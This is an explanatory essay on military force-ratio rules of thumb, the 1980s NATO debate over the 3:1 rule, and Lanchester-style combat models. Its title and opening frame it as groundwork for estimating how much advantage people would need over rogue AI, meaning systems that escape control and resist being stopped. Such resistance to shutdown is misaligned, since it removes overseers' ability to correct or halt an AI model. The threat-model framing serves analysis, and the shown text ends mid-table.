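# Force-ratio rules of thumb in conventional war and counterinsurgency, and what they can teach about rogue AI

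## What the ratios say and where they came from

In military planning, a force ratio is the strength of the attacking force divided by the strength of the defending force. Two rules of thumb are common among soldiers, historians and officials. The 3:1 rule, for conventional war between organised armies, holds that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. *COIN Manpower Ratios* (Thiel, 2011) reports that the US Army teaches new second lieutenants to plan on 3:1 for a successful attack, and 5:1 for an attack in a city. The other rule is for counterinsurgency, the effort of a government and its allies to defeat an armed movement that lives among the population. It holds that this takes about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants.

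Both rules are disputed. Someone estimating how large an advantage people would need over rogue AI (AI systems that act outside the control of those responsible for them and resist being stopped) may well turn to them anyway, because there are no past wars against rogue AI to study. Whether the rules can support such an estimate depends first on what each rule means, and "the 3:1 rule" refers to several different claims.

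### Five versions of the 3:1 rule

In the familiar version of the 3:1 rule, an attacker with three times the defender's strength can expect to succeed, and an attacker with less should expect to fail. Historians tend to use it in this form. The Dupuy Institute's *The 3-to-1 Rule in Histories* (2017) quotes Karl-Heinz Frieser, who calls 3:1 a military rule of thumb and says the figure rises against strong fortifications such as the Maginot Line. The institute's *The 3-to-1 Rule in Recent History Books* (2018) quotes a German history of the Eastern Front that applies the rule to the battle of Kursk, but only at the tactical level, meaning to single fights and not whole campaigns.

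US Army staff officers learned a weaker version of the rule. A student text that the Army's staff college issued in July 1991 gave a defender a roughly 50-50 chance of beating an attacker three times as strong. In *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), the Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that keeps databases of historical battles, traces this version no further back than that text. The practical advice was to begin a plan by placing each unit against an enemy unit one size larger, such as a battalion against a regiment, and then adjust with reinforcements, artillery or a withdrawal to better ground. FM 6-0, the Army's manual for commanders and their staffs, gives similar rules of thumb in a table of "historical minimum planning ratios". The table read as follows in a draft publication of July 2019.

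| Friendly mission | Friendly : enemy |
|---|---|
| Delay | 1:6 |
| Deliberate defence | 1:3 |
| Hasty defence | 1:2.5 |
| Counterattack | 1:1 |
| Hasty attack | 2.5:1 |
| Deliberate attack | 3:1 |
| Penetration (lead element) | 18:1 |

A deliberate attack at 3:1 and a deliberate defence at 1:3 are the same battle seen from opposite sides, so planners on both sides would find that they had met the minimum ratio. This is consistent if 3:1 means an even fight, but not if it means that the attacker wins.

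The remaining versions concern losses. Patrick Allen of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, described the rule in 1992 as the claim that at 3:1 both sides lose the same fraction of their force per unit of time, provided that the terrain is mixed and the defender has prepared positions. The force ratio at which these fractions are equal is called the break-even ratio. FM 105-5, the Army's manual for umpires in training manoeuvres, gave different rules. In the 1958 edition, casualties were inversely proportional to strength, so an attacker with a 5:1 advantage would suffer a fifth as many casualties as the defender. The 1967 edition had a separate rule for armour, under which the attacker's losses equalled the defender's at 3:1, and were half the defender's at 4:1 and a third at 5:1. The Dupuy Institute compared the three casualty rules, called them highly contradictory, and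 found that records of past battles supported none of them.

The versions differ widely for the same pair of forces. Suppose 3,000 attackers fight 1,000 defenders, and at some point the defenders have lost 100.

| Version | Prediction at 3,000 against 1,000 | Attackers lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs 3:1 | Attacker has just enough to win | No prediction |
| Even chance (student text, 1991) | Defender holds about half the time | No prediction |
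| Equal fractions (RAND, 1992) | Each side has lost 10% | 300 |
| Equal numbers (FM 105-5, 1967, armour only) | Attacker has lost 3.3%, defender 10% | 100 |
| Inverse ratio (FM 105-5, 1958) | Attacker has lost 1.1%, defender 10% | 33 |

The versions start from the same ratio but diverge further as the fight goes on. When the defender is down to 500, the RAND version leaves 1,500 attackers, so the odds are still 3:1 and the fight is a stalemate. The 1967 rule leaves at least 2,500 attackers and the 1958 rule more than 2,800, so the odds are 5:1 or better and the defender is close to collapse.

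When both sides lose the same share of their men, the winner depends on how much loss each side will take before giving up. If both give up after losing the same share, the RAND version and the even-chance version agree. If attackers usually break off sooner than defenders, an attacker at 3:1 will lose more often than he wins.

### What is counted, and over what stretch of front

The soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy asked whether the 3:1 rule compared men, weapons, firepower or something else. The Dupuy Institute, which is named after him, reports that no original statement of the rule exists to settle the question. The ratio depends heavily on what is counted. The War Department's *Umpire Manual* (1944), an early edition of FM 105-5, had umpires add up points for weapons. A rifle at close range scored 1, an automatic rifle 3, a heavy machine gun 10 and an 81-mm mortar 15. Weapons that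 could not fire effectively in the action, such as those in reserve, scored nothing, and infantry under artillery fire lost half its points. If the 1,000 defenders in the example have 900 rifles and 100 heavy machine guns, and the 3,000 attackers have a rifle each, the attackers' 3:1 advantage in men is only about 1.6:1 in firepower.

A still broader measure is combat power, which is strength adjusted for weapons, terrain, posture, training, morale and anything else that affects fighting value. It comes closest to what a commander wants to know but is the hardest to measure. FM 6-0 has planners roughly estimate force ratios for units two levels below their own and then weigh strengths against weaknesses, a process it describes as largely subjective. It also warns them against recommending plans "based solely on mathematical analysis of force ratios". *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian,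 2019) recounts how the US command in Vietnam assessed one US Army battalion as worth two Viet Cong battalions and one Marine battalion as worth three. On that basis, 17 arriving battalions, 13 Army and 4 Marine, were equivalent to 38 South Vietnamese battalions. The assessment may have been right, but a planner who can double or triple a unit's value by judgement can reach most ratios he needs.

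The level at which forces are counted matters as much as the unit of count. A sector is one stretch of front where a battle takes place, and the theatre is the whole front. Suppose two armies of 1,000 face each other across ten sectors, with 100 defenders in each. The theatre ratio is 1:1. If the attacker leaves 50 men in each of nine sectors, he has 550 for the tenth, where the ratio is 5.5:1 until the defender moves troops to meet him. One can therefore infer little about any sector from the theatre ratio without knowing how fast each side can concentrate and react.

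Army doctrine mixes these levels. In FM 3-0 (2017), a diagram of a single penetration, an attack meant to rupture the defence on a narrow front, shows 3:1 for the corps's supporting operations, 9:1 for its decisive operation and 18:1 for the leading battalion. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Army Force Ratios* (2018) could find no source for these figures, since the manual cites none. It accepts that the Allies reached 9:1 somewhere during the breakout from Normandy in 1944, but points out that this does not show they needed 9:1 to break through.

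### Where the trail of the 3:1 rule ends

People sometimes credit the rule to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in the 1830s. He thought superior numbers were the most important factor in an engagement once they were great enough to outweigh the rest, and he advised bringing as many troops as possible to the decisive point. But the threshold he names is two to one. He could find only two cases in modern Europe of an army defeating one about twice its size or larger. Frederick the Great won both, at Leuthen with about 30,000 men against 80,000 and at Rossbach with 25,000 against 50,000. Clausewitz concluded that a superiority of no more than two to one would secure victory however adverse the other circumstances. This applies to the larger army whether it attacks or defends, and at Leuthen the smaller army attacked. He also rejected reducing war to a formula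 of numbers at a given time and place.

He held that defence is the stronger form of war, which gives a reason to expect some ratio above 1:1 but not 3:1 in particular. *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (Biddle 1989) sets out the argument. In battle, terrain helps only the defender, and surprise and envelopment work even better for a defender counterattacking troops exhausted by their advance than they do for the attacker. Over a longer campaign, the attacker must also garrison conquered ground and guard lengthening supply lines.

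The 3:1 ratio itself appears later. Christian found two nineteenth-century traces of it, both at second hand. One is an 1863 letter in which Abraham Lincoln reasoned that the ratio of forces defending Richmond should also hold for the defence of Washington. The other is German doctrine at the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, which called for 3:1 against a defender of equal training, equipment and morale, according to a British official history published in 1948. The German doctrine is the early statement closest to the modern rule.

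Christian dates the ratio's first appearance in American doctrine to the 1955 edition of FM 105-5, but the earliest documented version is in the 1944 manual, as a rule for umpires refereeing exercises. Umpires were to let infantry advance only with fire superiority of at least 2:1, and generally 3 or 4:1, rising to 5:1 or more against a defender with good cover. The War Department set these high thresholds because umpires tended to let attackers advance on a slim advantage. It appealed to "war experience" but cited no battle. In a surprise or flank attack, troops could advance with no superiority at all.

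Other figures were in use at the same time. In 1941, planners working out how large an army the United States would need took 2:1 as the normal requirement for an offensive and applied it to the whole German army. They dropped it when they found that the Allies could not raise the 700 to 900 divisions it implied. The 1976 edition of FM 100-5, written for the defence of Western Europe against the Soviet Union, stated that a defender could beat an attacker about three times as strong, and that an attacker needed at least 6:1. Three years later General William DePuy, who had overseen that manual, wrote that Army analysts using a database of battles had arrived at 2.6, and that the Army settled on 3 as "a good round figure". But 3:1 had been in the umpires' manual for decades, so the rule cannot have come from this rounding. The Army seems instead to have fitted the analysts' result to an existing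 custom. The 3:1 rule soon figured in the scholarly dispute between John Mearsheimer and Joshua Epstein over NATO's prospects in the 1980s.

General Omar Bradley complained that umpires' strict use of ratios had shaped the thinking of tactical leaders, some of whom failed to seize the initiative or surrendered in exercises when they had no need to. Belief in the ratios also creates a selection effect in the historical evidence. Commanders who believe in 3:1 will attack at lower odds mainly when they have some other reason for confidence, such as surprise or better troops, so the battles that took place do not fairly show the effect of a given ratio.

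### Three measures for counterinsurgency

An insurgency usually has no front, and the insurgents try to hide. Planners have used three measures of how many troops a government needs.

The tie-down ratio is the number of counterinsurgents per insurgent, and the traditional requirement is 10 or 15 to 1. Thiel says writers repeat the 10:1 figure so often that it passes for fact, although no documented statistical analysis supports it. The US command in Vietnam used it to justify requests for troops until General William Westmoreland judged it unattainable and settled for 3:1, arguing that artillery and air power made up the difference.

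Troop density is the number of security forces per 1,000 inhabitants. Its best-known statement is in paragraph 1-67 of FM 3-24, the counterinsurgency manual that the US Army and Marine Corps issued in December 2006. The paragraph notes that planners in earlier conflicts assumed they needed 10 or 15 counterinsurgents per insurgent, but says that no fixed ratio of troops to enemy fighters guarantees success, because conditions and insurgent methods vary too much. It recommends troop density as a better gauge, counting local soldiers and police as well as foreign troops. It says most recommendations fall between 20 and 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents of the area of operations, the part of the country where the counterinsurgency is fought. Twenty is "often considered the minimum", though even this depends heavily on the situation. Thiel and Christian both present the manual as passing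 on the 10:1 rule, but the paragraph comes closer to rejecting it. FM 6-0 repeated the density figures in 2014, around the time the counterinsurgency manuals dropped them.

The phrase about the area of operations is easy to overlook, but it greatly affects the size of the force required. If a country has 30 million people and the fighting is confined to provinces with 10 million, 20 per 1,000 means 200,000 troops and police. Applying the ratio to the whole country would mean 600,000.

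The force-to-space ratio is the number of troops per unit of area, or per kilometre of front in conventional war. T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who served with the Arab revolt against the Ottoman Empire in the First World War, gave the classic example in *Seven Pillars of Wisdom*. He reckoned that the Turks would need a fortified post for every four square miles, with at least twenty men in each, to hold the country against rebels who might appear anywhere. That came to 600,000 men, and the Turks had about 100,000. The total implies an area of about 120,000 square miles, which falls within Lawrence's own estimates of 100,000 to 140,000. He was writing as a leader of the revolt to explain why it could not lose, and his total assumes that the Turks had to guard every part of the territory at once.

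The tie-down rule depends on the number of insurgents, the density rule on the number of inhabitants, and Lawrence's rule on area. In a province of 10,000 square miles with a million inhabitants and 2,000 insurgents, the tie-down rule gives a requirement of 20,000 to 30,000 counterinsurgents, the density rule 20,000 to 25,000, and Lawrence's five men per square mile 50,000. If the number of insurgents doubles, the tie-down requirement doubles and the other two do not change. The density rule is easier to apply because a government can count its inhabitants but can only guess at the number of insurgents. However, it gives the same requirement whether the province has 200 insurgents or 20,000.

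## The 1980s debate over NATO's defence of Central Europe

In the 1980s, American scholars debated whether the 3:1 rule could predict how a war in Central Europe would go. The NATO alliance (the United States, Canada and much of Western Europe) faced the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies) across the border between West and East Germany. The Pact had somewhat more troops and many more tanks. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, used the 3:1 rule in 1982 to argue that NATO could still hold. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, attacked both the rule and the habit of judging armies by ratios. Trevor Dupuy joined the debate because Epstein had relied on his battle research and Mearsheimer had disputed it.

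Most of the debate appeared in the journal *International Security*. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) describes it as part of a larger quarrel over the Reagan administration's policy towards the Soviet Union. Biddle, who surveyed the arguments in 1989, thought this focus on policy had narrowed them. The disputants mostly wanted to know whether current spending was adequate, and an analyst can often answer that with cautious assumptions and without a general theory of why attacks succeed. Biddle found little or no theory stated clearly enough to test against experience. The debate is therefore evidence of how much well-informed people could establish by argument.

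### Mearsheimer's case that NATO could hold

In *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, Mearsheimer assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only if it expected a quick victory, in which its armour broke NATO's line and drove deep behind it before the war settled into attrition. To deter an attack, NATO therefore had to be able to prevent a breakthrough, but it did not have to be able to defeat the Pact.

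He then put the Pact's advantage at about 1.2:1 in standing manpower, 2.5:1 in tanks and 2.8:1 in artillery, though he rated NATO's artillery as better. A 1986 Christian Science Monitor article, *Europe*, gave different ratios of 2.6:1 in tanks, 3.2:1 in artillery and rocket launchers, and 4.6:1 in antitank guns. Analysts combined such counts into a single figure using the armoured division equivalent (ADE). *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (Kupchan 1989), a review of the methods then in use, explains that the analyst scores each weapon, weights the scores by type of weapon, and adds them up for each division. One ADE is roughly the strength of an average American armoured division. Andrew Hamilton, another participant in the debate, estimated that the Pact would have about 81 ADEs after 100 days of mobilisation and NATO about 46, a ratio of just under 1.8:1.

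Time mattered because both sides would call up reserves. Mearsheimer expected NATO to detect a full Pact mobilisation almost immediately and to respond. If it responded promptly, it could keep the Pact's overall advantage below 2:1, which he thought desirable but not strictly necessary.

Mearsheimer then applied the 3:1 rule. NATO planned to defend close to the border and had few reserves behind the line, so he expected a handful of breakthrough battles there to decide the war. The attacker would need about 3:1 in each battle, and Soviet doctrine called for 5:1. With an overall advantage of less than 2:1, the Pact could mass enough troops to reach the ratio it needed on one axis but would struggle to do so on several at once.

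Space limited the attacker further. Kupchan cites Posen's *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984) for a theoretical maximum of one ADE per 12.5 km of front. At that density, a 65-km sector, the width of the British one, has room for about five attacking ADEs. If two ADEs defend it, the attacker's advantage at any one time is at most 2.6:1, however many divisions are waiting behind. Mearsheimer compared this with "crossing the T" in naval warfare, where a line of ships fires on the leading ship of a column while the rest of the column can hardly reply. The waiting divisions can replace losses, but sending them in one after another produces the slow battle of attrition that he thought the Soviets wanted to avoid. Towns and antitank missiles would also slow the attacker.

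Finally, he doubted that the Soviet army could exploit a gap if it made one. Its command system left junior leaders little initiative, many of its conscripts in East Germany were inexperienced, and the Soviet Union could not be sure of its allies.

Several of these reasons have nothing to do with the 3:1 rule, but the rule made an overall disadvantage of nearly 2:1 look tolerable. If attackers could usually break through at 1.5:1, then on Hamilton's figures the Pact had enough forces to do so without concentrating them. Against 81 Pact ADEs, NATO needed 27 to keep the ratio at 3:1, about 41 to keep it at 2:1, and 54 to keep it at 1.5:1. It had 46, which was far more than it needed at 3:1 but too few at 1.5:1. Kupchan points out that the debate in the United States was over adding or removing one or two ADEs.

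### The nine battles

Epstein objected that the 3:1 rule is static. It predicts the result from the forces at the outset, whereas a dynamic model uses the result of each day's fighting as the starting point for the next. He had already argued in *The Calculus of Conventional War* (1985) that analysts should use dynamic models and not just compare inventories of weapons. In *Dynamic Analysis and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (1988), he added historical evidence against the rule by listing nine breakthrough battles that, by his count, attackers had won with less than 3:1. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Validity Of The 3-1 Rule Of Combat* (2017), Epstein also cited Dupuy, who had found no historical support for the rule and thought there was a limit to what superior numbers could achieve.

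Mearsheimer replied in *Assessing the Conventional Balance* (1989) that Epstein had used faulty data and ignored surprise and troop quality. The rule, as he now explained it, concerned breakthrough battles. He argued that counting ADEs was good enough for Central Europe because the two sides' troops were about equally skilled, but that where skill differed, the analyst had to adjust the scores first. He therefore recalculated Epstein's nine battles using Dupuy's formula for combat power. The attacker's advantage now exceeded 3:1 in seven battles and came close to it in the other two.

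Epstein answered in the same issue that a rule needing this much repair was too obscure to test. Mearsheimer had not explained how to adjust ADE scores for skill, what made a battle a breakthrough battle, or whether to count reserves in the initial ratio. Kupchan agreed with Mearsheimer that the nine battles did not clearly refute the rule, but pointed out that combat power and ADEs are different measures. By switching from ADEs to combat power, Mearsheimer had conceded that weapon scores alone are an inadequate basis for a force ratio.

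A more serious weakness of the recalculation is that requiring 3:1 in combat power counts the defender's advantage twice. Dupuy's formula already includes terrain and prepared positions, the usual reasons for expecting an attacker to need more than 1:1. Suppose that good positions double the value of 1,000 defenders, and 3,000 equally skilled men attack them. The ratio is 3:1 in men but 1.5:1 in combat power. Requiring 3:1 in combat power would mean requiring 6,000 attackers. Dupuy himself set the threshold at 1:1. The Dupuy Institute quotes a general principle from his book *Understanding War* (1987) that superior combat power always wins.

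Moreover, all nine battles were victories for the attacker. If the two sides of the debate agree on how to measure the force ratio, these battles can show that some attackers won below a given ratio. Estimating how often attackers lose at that ratio would require data on failed attacks too.

Dupuy's organisation had assembled a database of about 600 battles, which Army analysts were using. Mearsheimer questioned both the data and Dupuy's conclusions, and some of his doubts were reasonable. Kupchan notes that many of the battles were not breakthrough battles, that the defender did not always have prepared positions, and that the ratios did not account for the quality of the forces. Even many attackers' victories at low force ratios in such a database would not disprove a rule that applies only to breakthroughs against prepared defenders of equal skill.

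Dupuy defended his research in *Combat Data and the 3:1 Rule* (1989) and listed what he considered Mearsheimer's errors. In another paper that year, excerpted by The Dupuy Institute, he called his method "actuarial". Like an insurer, he estimated what was likely across a large set of reliable cases and did not claim to predict any single one. He warned that a single historical example can mislead because the data are wrong or the case is untypical. That warning applies to Epstein's nine battles as much as to anything Mearsheimer cited. The editors of *International Security* ended the exchange after Dupuy's reply.

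This part of the debate was mainly about definitions. Mearsheimer and Epstein disagreed about some of the numbers in the nine battles, but correct numbers would not have settled the dispute, because Epstein was testing a rule about raw counts of troops and weapons, while Mearsheimer was defending a rule about forces adjusted for quality and circumstance. If they had first agreed on what to count and which kind of battle the rule covered, they could have used a large enough set of battles to check whether attackers usually fail below 3:1.

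### Epstein's Adaptive Dynamic Model

Epstein's alternative to the 3:1 rule was the Adaptive Dynamic Model, in which both sides adjust to their losses as the battle goes on. The attacker will accept losses up to a certain rate in order to advance. The defender also has a limit, and gives up ground to reduce his losses when they exceed it.

McLennan-Smith, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic processes in a discrete model of ground combat*, give the ground part of the model in daily steps, leaving out Epstein's equations for air power. A and D are the strengths of the attacker and the defender, α and δ the fractions of their forces that they lose in a day, and a and d the fractions that they will tolerate. The attacker's pace, g, is the rate of loss he will accept that day if the defender stands still. W is the speed of the defender's retreat in kilometres per day, up to a maximum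 Wmax. The exchange ratio, ρ, is the number of attackers lost for each defender lost. The rules are:

- α = g × (1 − W/Wmax)
- δ = αA / (ρD)
- next day's W = W + (Wmax − W) × (δ − d)/(1 − d) if δ is at least d, and 0 if it is less
- next day's g = g + (a − g) × (a − α)/a

Under the first rule, the attacker loses fewer men the faster the defender retreats, because the two sides are in less contact. Under the second, the defender's losses are calculated from the attacker's using an exchange ratio. Under the third, the defender retreats faster the further his losses exceed his limit, and stands firm again once they fall below it. Under the fourth, the attacker presses harder as long as his losses are below his own limit. In Epstein's sample case, as McLennan-Smith and colleagues reproduce it, 350,000 attackers face 200,000 defenders. The attacker will tolerate losing 30% a day and the defender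 15%, figures chosen for illustration and far above real daily losses. The attacker's initial pace is 15%, the defender can retreat at up to 20 km a day, and the exchange ratio is 1.5.

On the first day the attacker loses 15% of his force, or 52,500 men. The defender loses 35,000, or 17.5%, which is more than he will accept, so on the second day he falls back, though only about 0.6 km. The attacker raises his pace to 22.5% and loses about 65,000 men that day, while the defender loses 43,000, or 26% of his remaining force. On the third day the defender falls back about 3 km. The attacker's pace rises again, to 24.5%, but his actual loss rate drops slightly, to about 21%, because he is now chasing a retreating enemy.

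In these equations, the attacker loses ρ times as many men each day as the defender, so A − ρD never changes. Here it is 350,000 − 1.5 × 200,000, or 50,000, which is the number of men the attacker has left after winning a fight to the end. When McLennan-Smith and colleagues let the exchange ratio vary a little at random from day to day, winning attackers had about 51,000 men left on average. With larger variation, the attacker was no longer certain to win.

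So the attacker wins if A/D is greater than ρ. When A/D equals ρ, both sides lose the same fraction of their force each day, so the exchange ratio is the model's break-even ratio. The table shows what happens to the same two armies at different exchange ratios.

| Exchange ratio | Attackers needed to break even | Result with 350,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 300,000 | Attacker wins with 50,000 left |
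| 1.75 | 350,000 | The two armies destroy each other |
| 2 | 400,000 | Defender wins with 25,000 left |
| 3 | 600,000 | Defender wins with about 83,000 left |

The ground model reproduces the RAND version of the 3:1 rule when the exchange ratio is set to 3, but Epstein's historical figure was 1.5. Much of his disagreement with Mearsheimer over ground combat is therefore about the value of this one number, which the model takes as an input. This was a factual question, and the one that better battle data would have helped most to answer.

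The retreat and the attacker's pace do not appear in the table. They affect how long the fight lasts and how much ground changes hands, but not who wins. Mearsheimer and Kupchan, who credits the point to Biddle, objected that a retreat in Epstein's model could change the outcome only by giving aircraft more time to inflict losses. Real commanders retreat to reach better ground or to prepare a counterattack. Either would change the exchange ratio, which Epstein had held fixed. By 1989 he was working on a version in which the ratio could vary.

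Retreat can also make losses worse. Kupchan describes the battle of Jitra, in Malaya, in December 1941, when Punjabi troops of an Indian division stopped a Japanese attempt to break through. The Punjabis were ordered back at three in the afternoon. The Japanese attacked again almost at once and had routed them by half past four. In Epstein's model, the same withdrawal would have reduced losses on both sides.

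NATO also had little room to retreat in Central Europe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the West German government could not accept trading its territory for time, and the distance from the border to the Rhine was too short for a traditional defence in depth. The English Channel is less than 500 km from the border, so an army retreating at the model's top speed of 20 km a day would reach it within 25 days.

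The model was also sensitive to small errors. In his study of a war in the Persian Gulf, Epstein tried lowering the defender's limit from 5% to 3% a day. The winner stayed the same, but the front moved by as much as 300 km. Douglas Karo, in an unpublished 1988 note that Kupchan cites, changed force sizes and exchange ratios by around 5%, and the Soviet Union then won several cases that Epstein had given to the United States. Both results fit the ground equations. The defender's limit affects the movement of the front, while the strengths and the exchange ratio decide the winner, and when A is close to ρD a change of a few per cent is enough to reverse the result. Yet Epstein used the model to recommend force levels to within one or two divisions.

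The model also behaved poorly at the extremes. McLennan-Smith and colleagues cite later work showing that it can produce daily losses of more than 100%. Still, its assumptions are explicit enough for critics to examine, unlike those of the 3:1 rule.

Even so, Epstein and Mearsheimer had fairly similar views on policy. Epstein saw no reason why NATO could not mount a strong conventional defence if the allies honoured their commitments and took some further steps, such as preparing obstacles. In *Conventional Force Reductions* (Epstein, 1990) he used the model to argue that NATO would become safer as the two alliances cut their forces to equal levels. This follows from the equations, because a 1:1 force ratio is below any exchange ratio that favours the defence.

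### Warning, mobilisation and ammunition

Other critics focused less on the rule than on Mearsheimer's assumptions about the forces involved. Eliot Cohen, a strategic scholar, argued in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988) that the optimists were too confident about NATO's readiness. He thought the Pact might attack from a "standing start", with little visible mobilisation, and collapse part of the front before NATO had fully deployed. Mearsheimer had considered and dismissed this possibility.

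Barry Posen was closer to Mearsheimer, whose 1982 article he had received favourably, and both men replied to Cohen in print in 1989. Posen assessed the balance with a model devised by Richard Kugler, in which the analyst enters the loss rates, the exchange ratio and the speed of advance directly. Kupchan thought that Posen claimed less for this model than Epstein did for his own. Posen used 3:1 only to check whether his assumptions were plausible, but he also multiplied NATO's weapon scores by 1.5 to correct for what he saw as a bias in the scoring. Applied to Hamilton's figures, that correction alone would reduce the Pact's advantage from nearly 1.8:1 to less than 1.2:1, a change that could matter as much as several years of rearmament.

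White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, used British government records to check some of the assumptions for the part of the front held by Britain's corps in West Germany. In 1977 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought that NATO might get only a week's firm warning of a fully prepared attack, and perhaps 48 hours if the Soviets gave up some preparation for surprise. The British chiefs of staff estimated in 1978 that mobilising the reserves would take 15 to 20 days. Full logistic support for British forces on the continent would take nearly four weeks.

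Mearsheimer's map placed four British divisions in the forward line, but according to White, only two were to fight there. A third was in reserve for counterattacks, and the fourth, mainly reservists, was to guard the rear some 100 km back. Having two divisions in the line instead of four doubles the initial force ratio against them, although a mobile reserve may be worth more than the same division spread along the front. Ammunition was a bigger problem, and force ratios based on tanks and guns don't measure it. Mearsheimer had expected NATO to stop the first offensive and then fight a long war of attrition, but in 1981 the chiefs of staff told the government that the British army in Germany could sustain conventional war for no more than four days.

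These are disagreements about facts, and on ammunition White's argument is much stronger for the British sector. But he goes too far when he concludes that the Pact would have won even from a standing start. The records describe British weaknesses in detail but would not reveal Soviet shortages, because they give only Western estimates of Soviet strength. Such estimates had been badly wrong before. Kupchan recalls that American officials credited the Pact with 175 divisions, each as strong as a NATO division, until analysts realised in the mid-1960s that it had neither the money nor the men for them.

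White also objects that Mearsheimer considered only an attack aimed at quick and complete victory, when the Soviets might instead have seized a limited piece of territory while NATO was unready. Richard Betts, a political scientist, had suggested in 1982 that a government may attack at poor odds because it fears that peace will be worse. Knowing whether the attacker has 3:1 on the main axes of a full invasion does not help much in either case.

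*The Case for Campaign Analysis* (Tecott and Halterman, 2021) defends the kind of work Mearsheimer was doing. It defines campaign analysis as the use of a model and techniques for managing uncertainty to answer a question about military operations. The analyst chooses the question, develops a scenario, builds a model, assigns values to its variables, tests how far the answer changes when those values change, and presents the results. Tecott and Halterman defend Mearsheimer's decision to leave out air power, because he had argued that it would favour NATO, so including it would only have strengthened his conclusion. Leaving out a factor for this reason is safe if the analyst is right about which side the factor favours.

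But Tecott and Halterman also warn against extrapolating too far from his single scenario, in which NATO mobilises soon after the Pact. If NATO had hesitated for ten days, the overall ratio, the number of brigades in place and the state of the defences would all have changed together, and a test that varied only one of them would have missed most of the danger.

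## What mathematical models say about a 3:1 ratio

Mearsheimer reasoned from a force ratio of a little under 2:1 across the whole front to the ratios the Warsaw Pact could reach in a few breakthrough battles. A mathematical model can help check part of this reasoning. If an attacker needs 3:1 to break even in a single battle, a model can show what that implies about the soldiers on each side, the ratio he needs across the whole front, and his chance of winning with that ratio. Most such models start from a pair of equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916.

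### The square law

Lanchester considered a fight in which everyone on both sides can see and aim at the enemy. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are firing and how effective each of them is. With A attackers and D defenders:

- attackers lost per day = Kd × D
- defenders lost per day = Ka × A

Kd is the number of attackers one defender puts out of action per day, and Ka is the number of defenders one attacker puts out of action per day.

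Suppose 3,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders, with Ka at 0.01 and Kd at 0.09. On the first day the defenders lose 30 men and the attackers lose 90, which is 3% of each force, so 3:1 is the break-even ratio. Breaking even at 3:1 requires each defender to be nine times as effective as each attacker. If each defender were only three times as effective, the two sides would lose equal numbers, and the defenders would run out of men first. The defenders need another factor of three because the attackers have three times as many men to lose.

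If the attacker brings 6,000 men, the defenders lose 60 on the first day, or 6%, while the attackers still lose 90, now only 1.5%. Doubling the force ratio improves the attacker's relative losses fourfold, which is why the model is called the square law. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives the law by dividing one equation by the other and integrating. The quantity Ka × A² − Kd × D² stays constant during the fight, and its sign determines who wins. If each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker, the attacker wins when A² is greater than 9D², or A is greater than 3D. An attack by 4,000 men on 1,000 would end with about 2,650 attackers left and no defenders.

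Numbers have this effect only if everyone fights at once. In MacKay's example, a red force is twice as large as a green force whose members are three times as effective. Red wins because 2² is more than 3. But if green can fight the two halves of the red force one after the other, green wins with nearly 60% of its own force left. The same thing happens at 3:1 if 3,000 attackers advance in three waves of 1,000. They all die and about 815 of the 1,000 defenders survive, whereas attacking together would have led to mutual destruction. This is the arithmetic behind Mearsheimer's comparison with "crossing the T".

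A ninefold advantage is large but not absurd. Good positions make defenders harder to hit and attackers easier to hit, because attackers must move into the open or through narrow approaches. If each effect gives defenders a threefold advantage, the combined advantage is ninefold.

### From one sector to the whole front

In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* (1995), Paul Davis of RAND used the square law and found that a 3:1 rule that holds in every sector usually does not hold for the theatre, because the attacker can choose where to concentrate.

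The model divides the front into separate sectors. The attacker fights in earnest on a few main sectors and only feints on the others, which keeps the defenders there in place while he loses little. Both sides hold some troops in reserve. F is the force ratio for the whole theatre, and Fm is the ratio on the main sectors.

The first step concerns losses. Under the square law with a ninefold advantage, the attacker loses 9/Fm men for every defender lost on the main sectors. That is three men at 3:1 but only one and a half at 6:1. Nearly all the losses occur on these sectors, so the same exchange ratio applies to the theatre. As in Epstein's model, break-even is the point where the exchange ratio equals the force ratio, which gives:

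F = 9/Fm

The second step is a count of troops. In Davis's nominal case, both sides keep a third of their forces in reserve, the defender has spread the rest evenly, and the main attack covers 20% of the front. On the other 80%, the attacker makes do with two men for every three defenders, a ratio of 0.667. The theatre ratio is the average of the sector ratios, weighted by where the defenders are:

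F = 0.2 × Fm + 0.8 × 0.667

Replacing Fm with 9/F and multiplying through by F gives:

F² − 0.534F − 1.8 = 0

The positive solution is F = 1.6, and Fm is then 5.5. An attacker who needs 3:1 to break even in any one sector therefore needs only about 1.6:1 to break even overall.

For example, 100 defenders hold each of ten sectors, and the attacker has 1,635 men in the line. He posts 67 on each of eight sectors, which leaves about 1,100 for the other two, or 550 on each. When the defenders on those two sectors have lost 20 men in total, the attacker has lost 33 there. Each side has then lost 2% of its whole front-line force, but on the two main sectors the defenders have lost 10% and the attackers 3%.

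So the attacker has the advantage in the main attack even when the theatre as a whole is at "break-even". If nobody sends help, he destroys all 200 defenders on the two sectors and loses about 180 men. An overall ratio of only 1.13:1 would have given him the 3:1 he needed for an even fight there. At 1.13:1 he has an even chance of breaking through, with heavy losses if he fails, whereas at 1.6:1 he will very probably break through and the planner's question is what he can do afterwards.

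Davis also worked out cases that favour one side or the other. If s is the share of the defender's front-line troops who are on the main sectors, Fo the ratio elsewhere, and r the fraction of the attacker's force in the line divided by the same fraction for the defender, the general equation is:

rF² − (1 − s) × Fo × F − 9s = 0

The table gives his four cases, together with the ratio on the main sectors that each one implies.

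| Case | Share of front attacked | Share of defender's line there | Ratio elsewhere | Attacker's reserve | Theatre break-even | Main-sector ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
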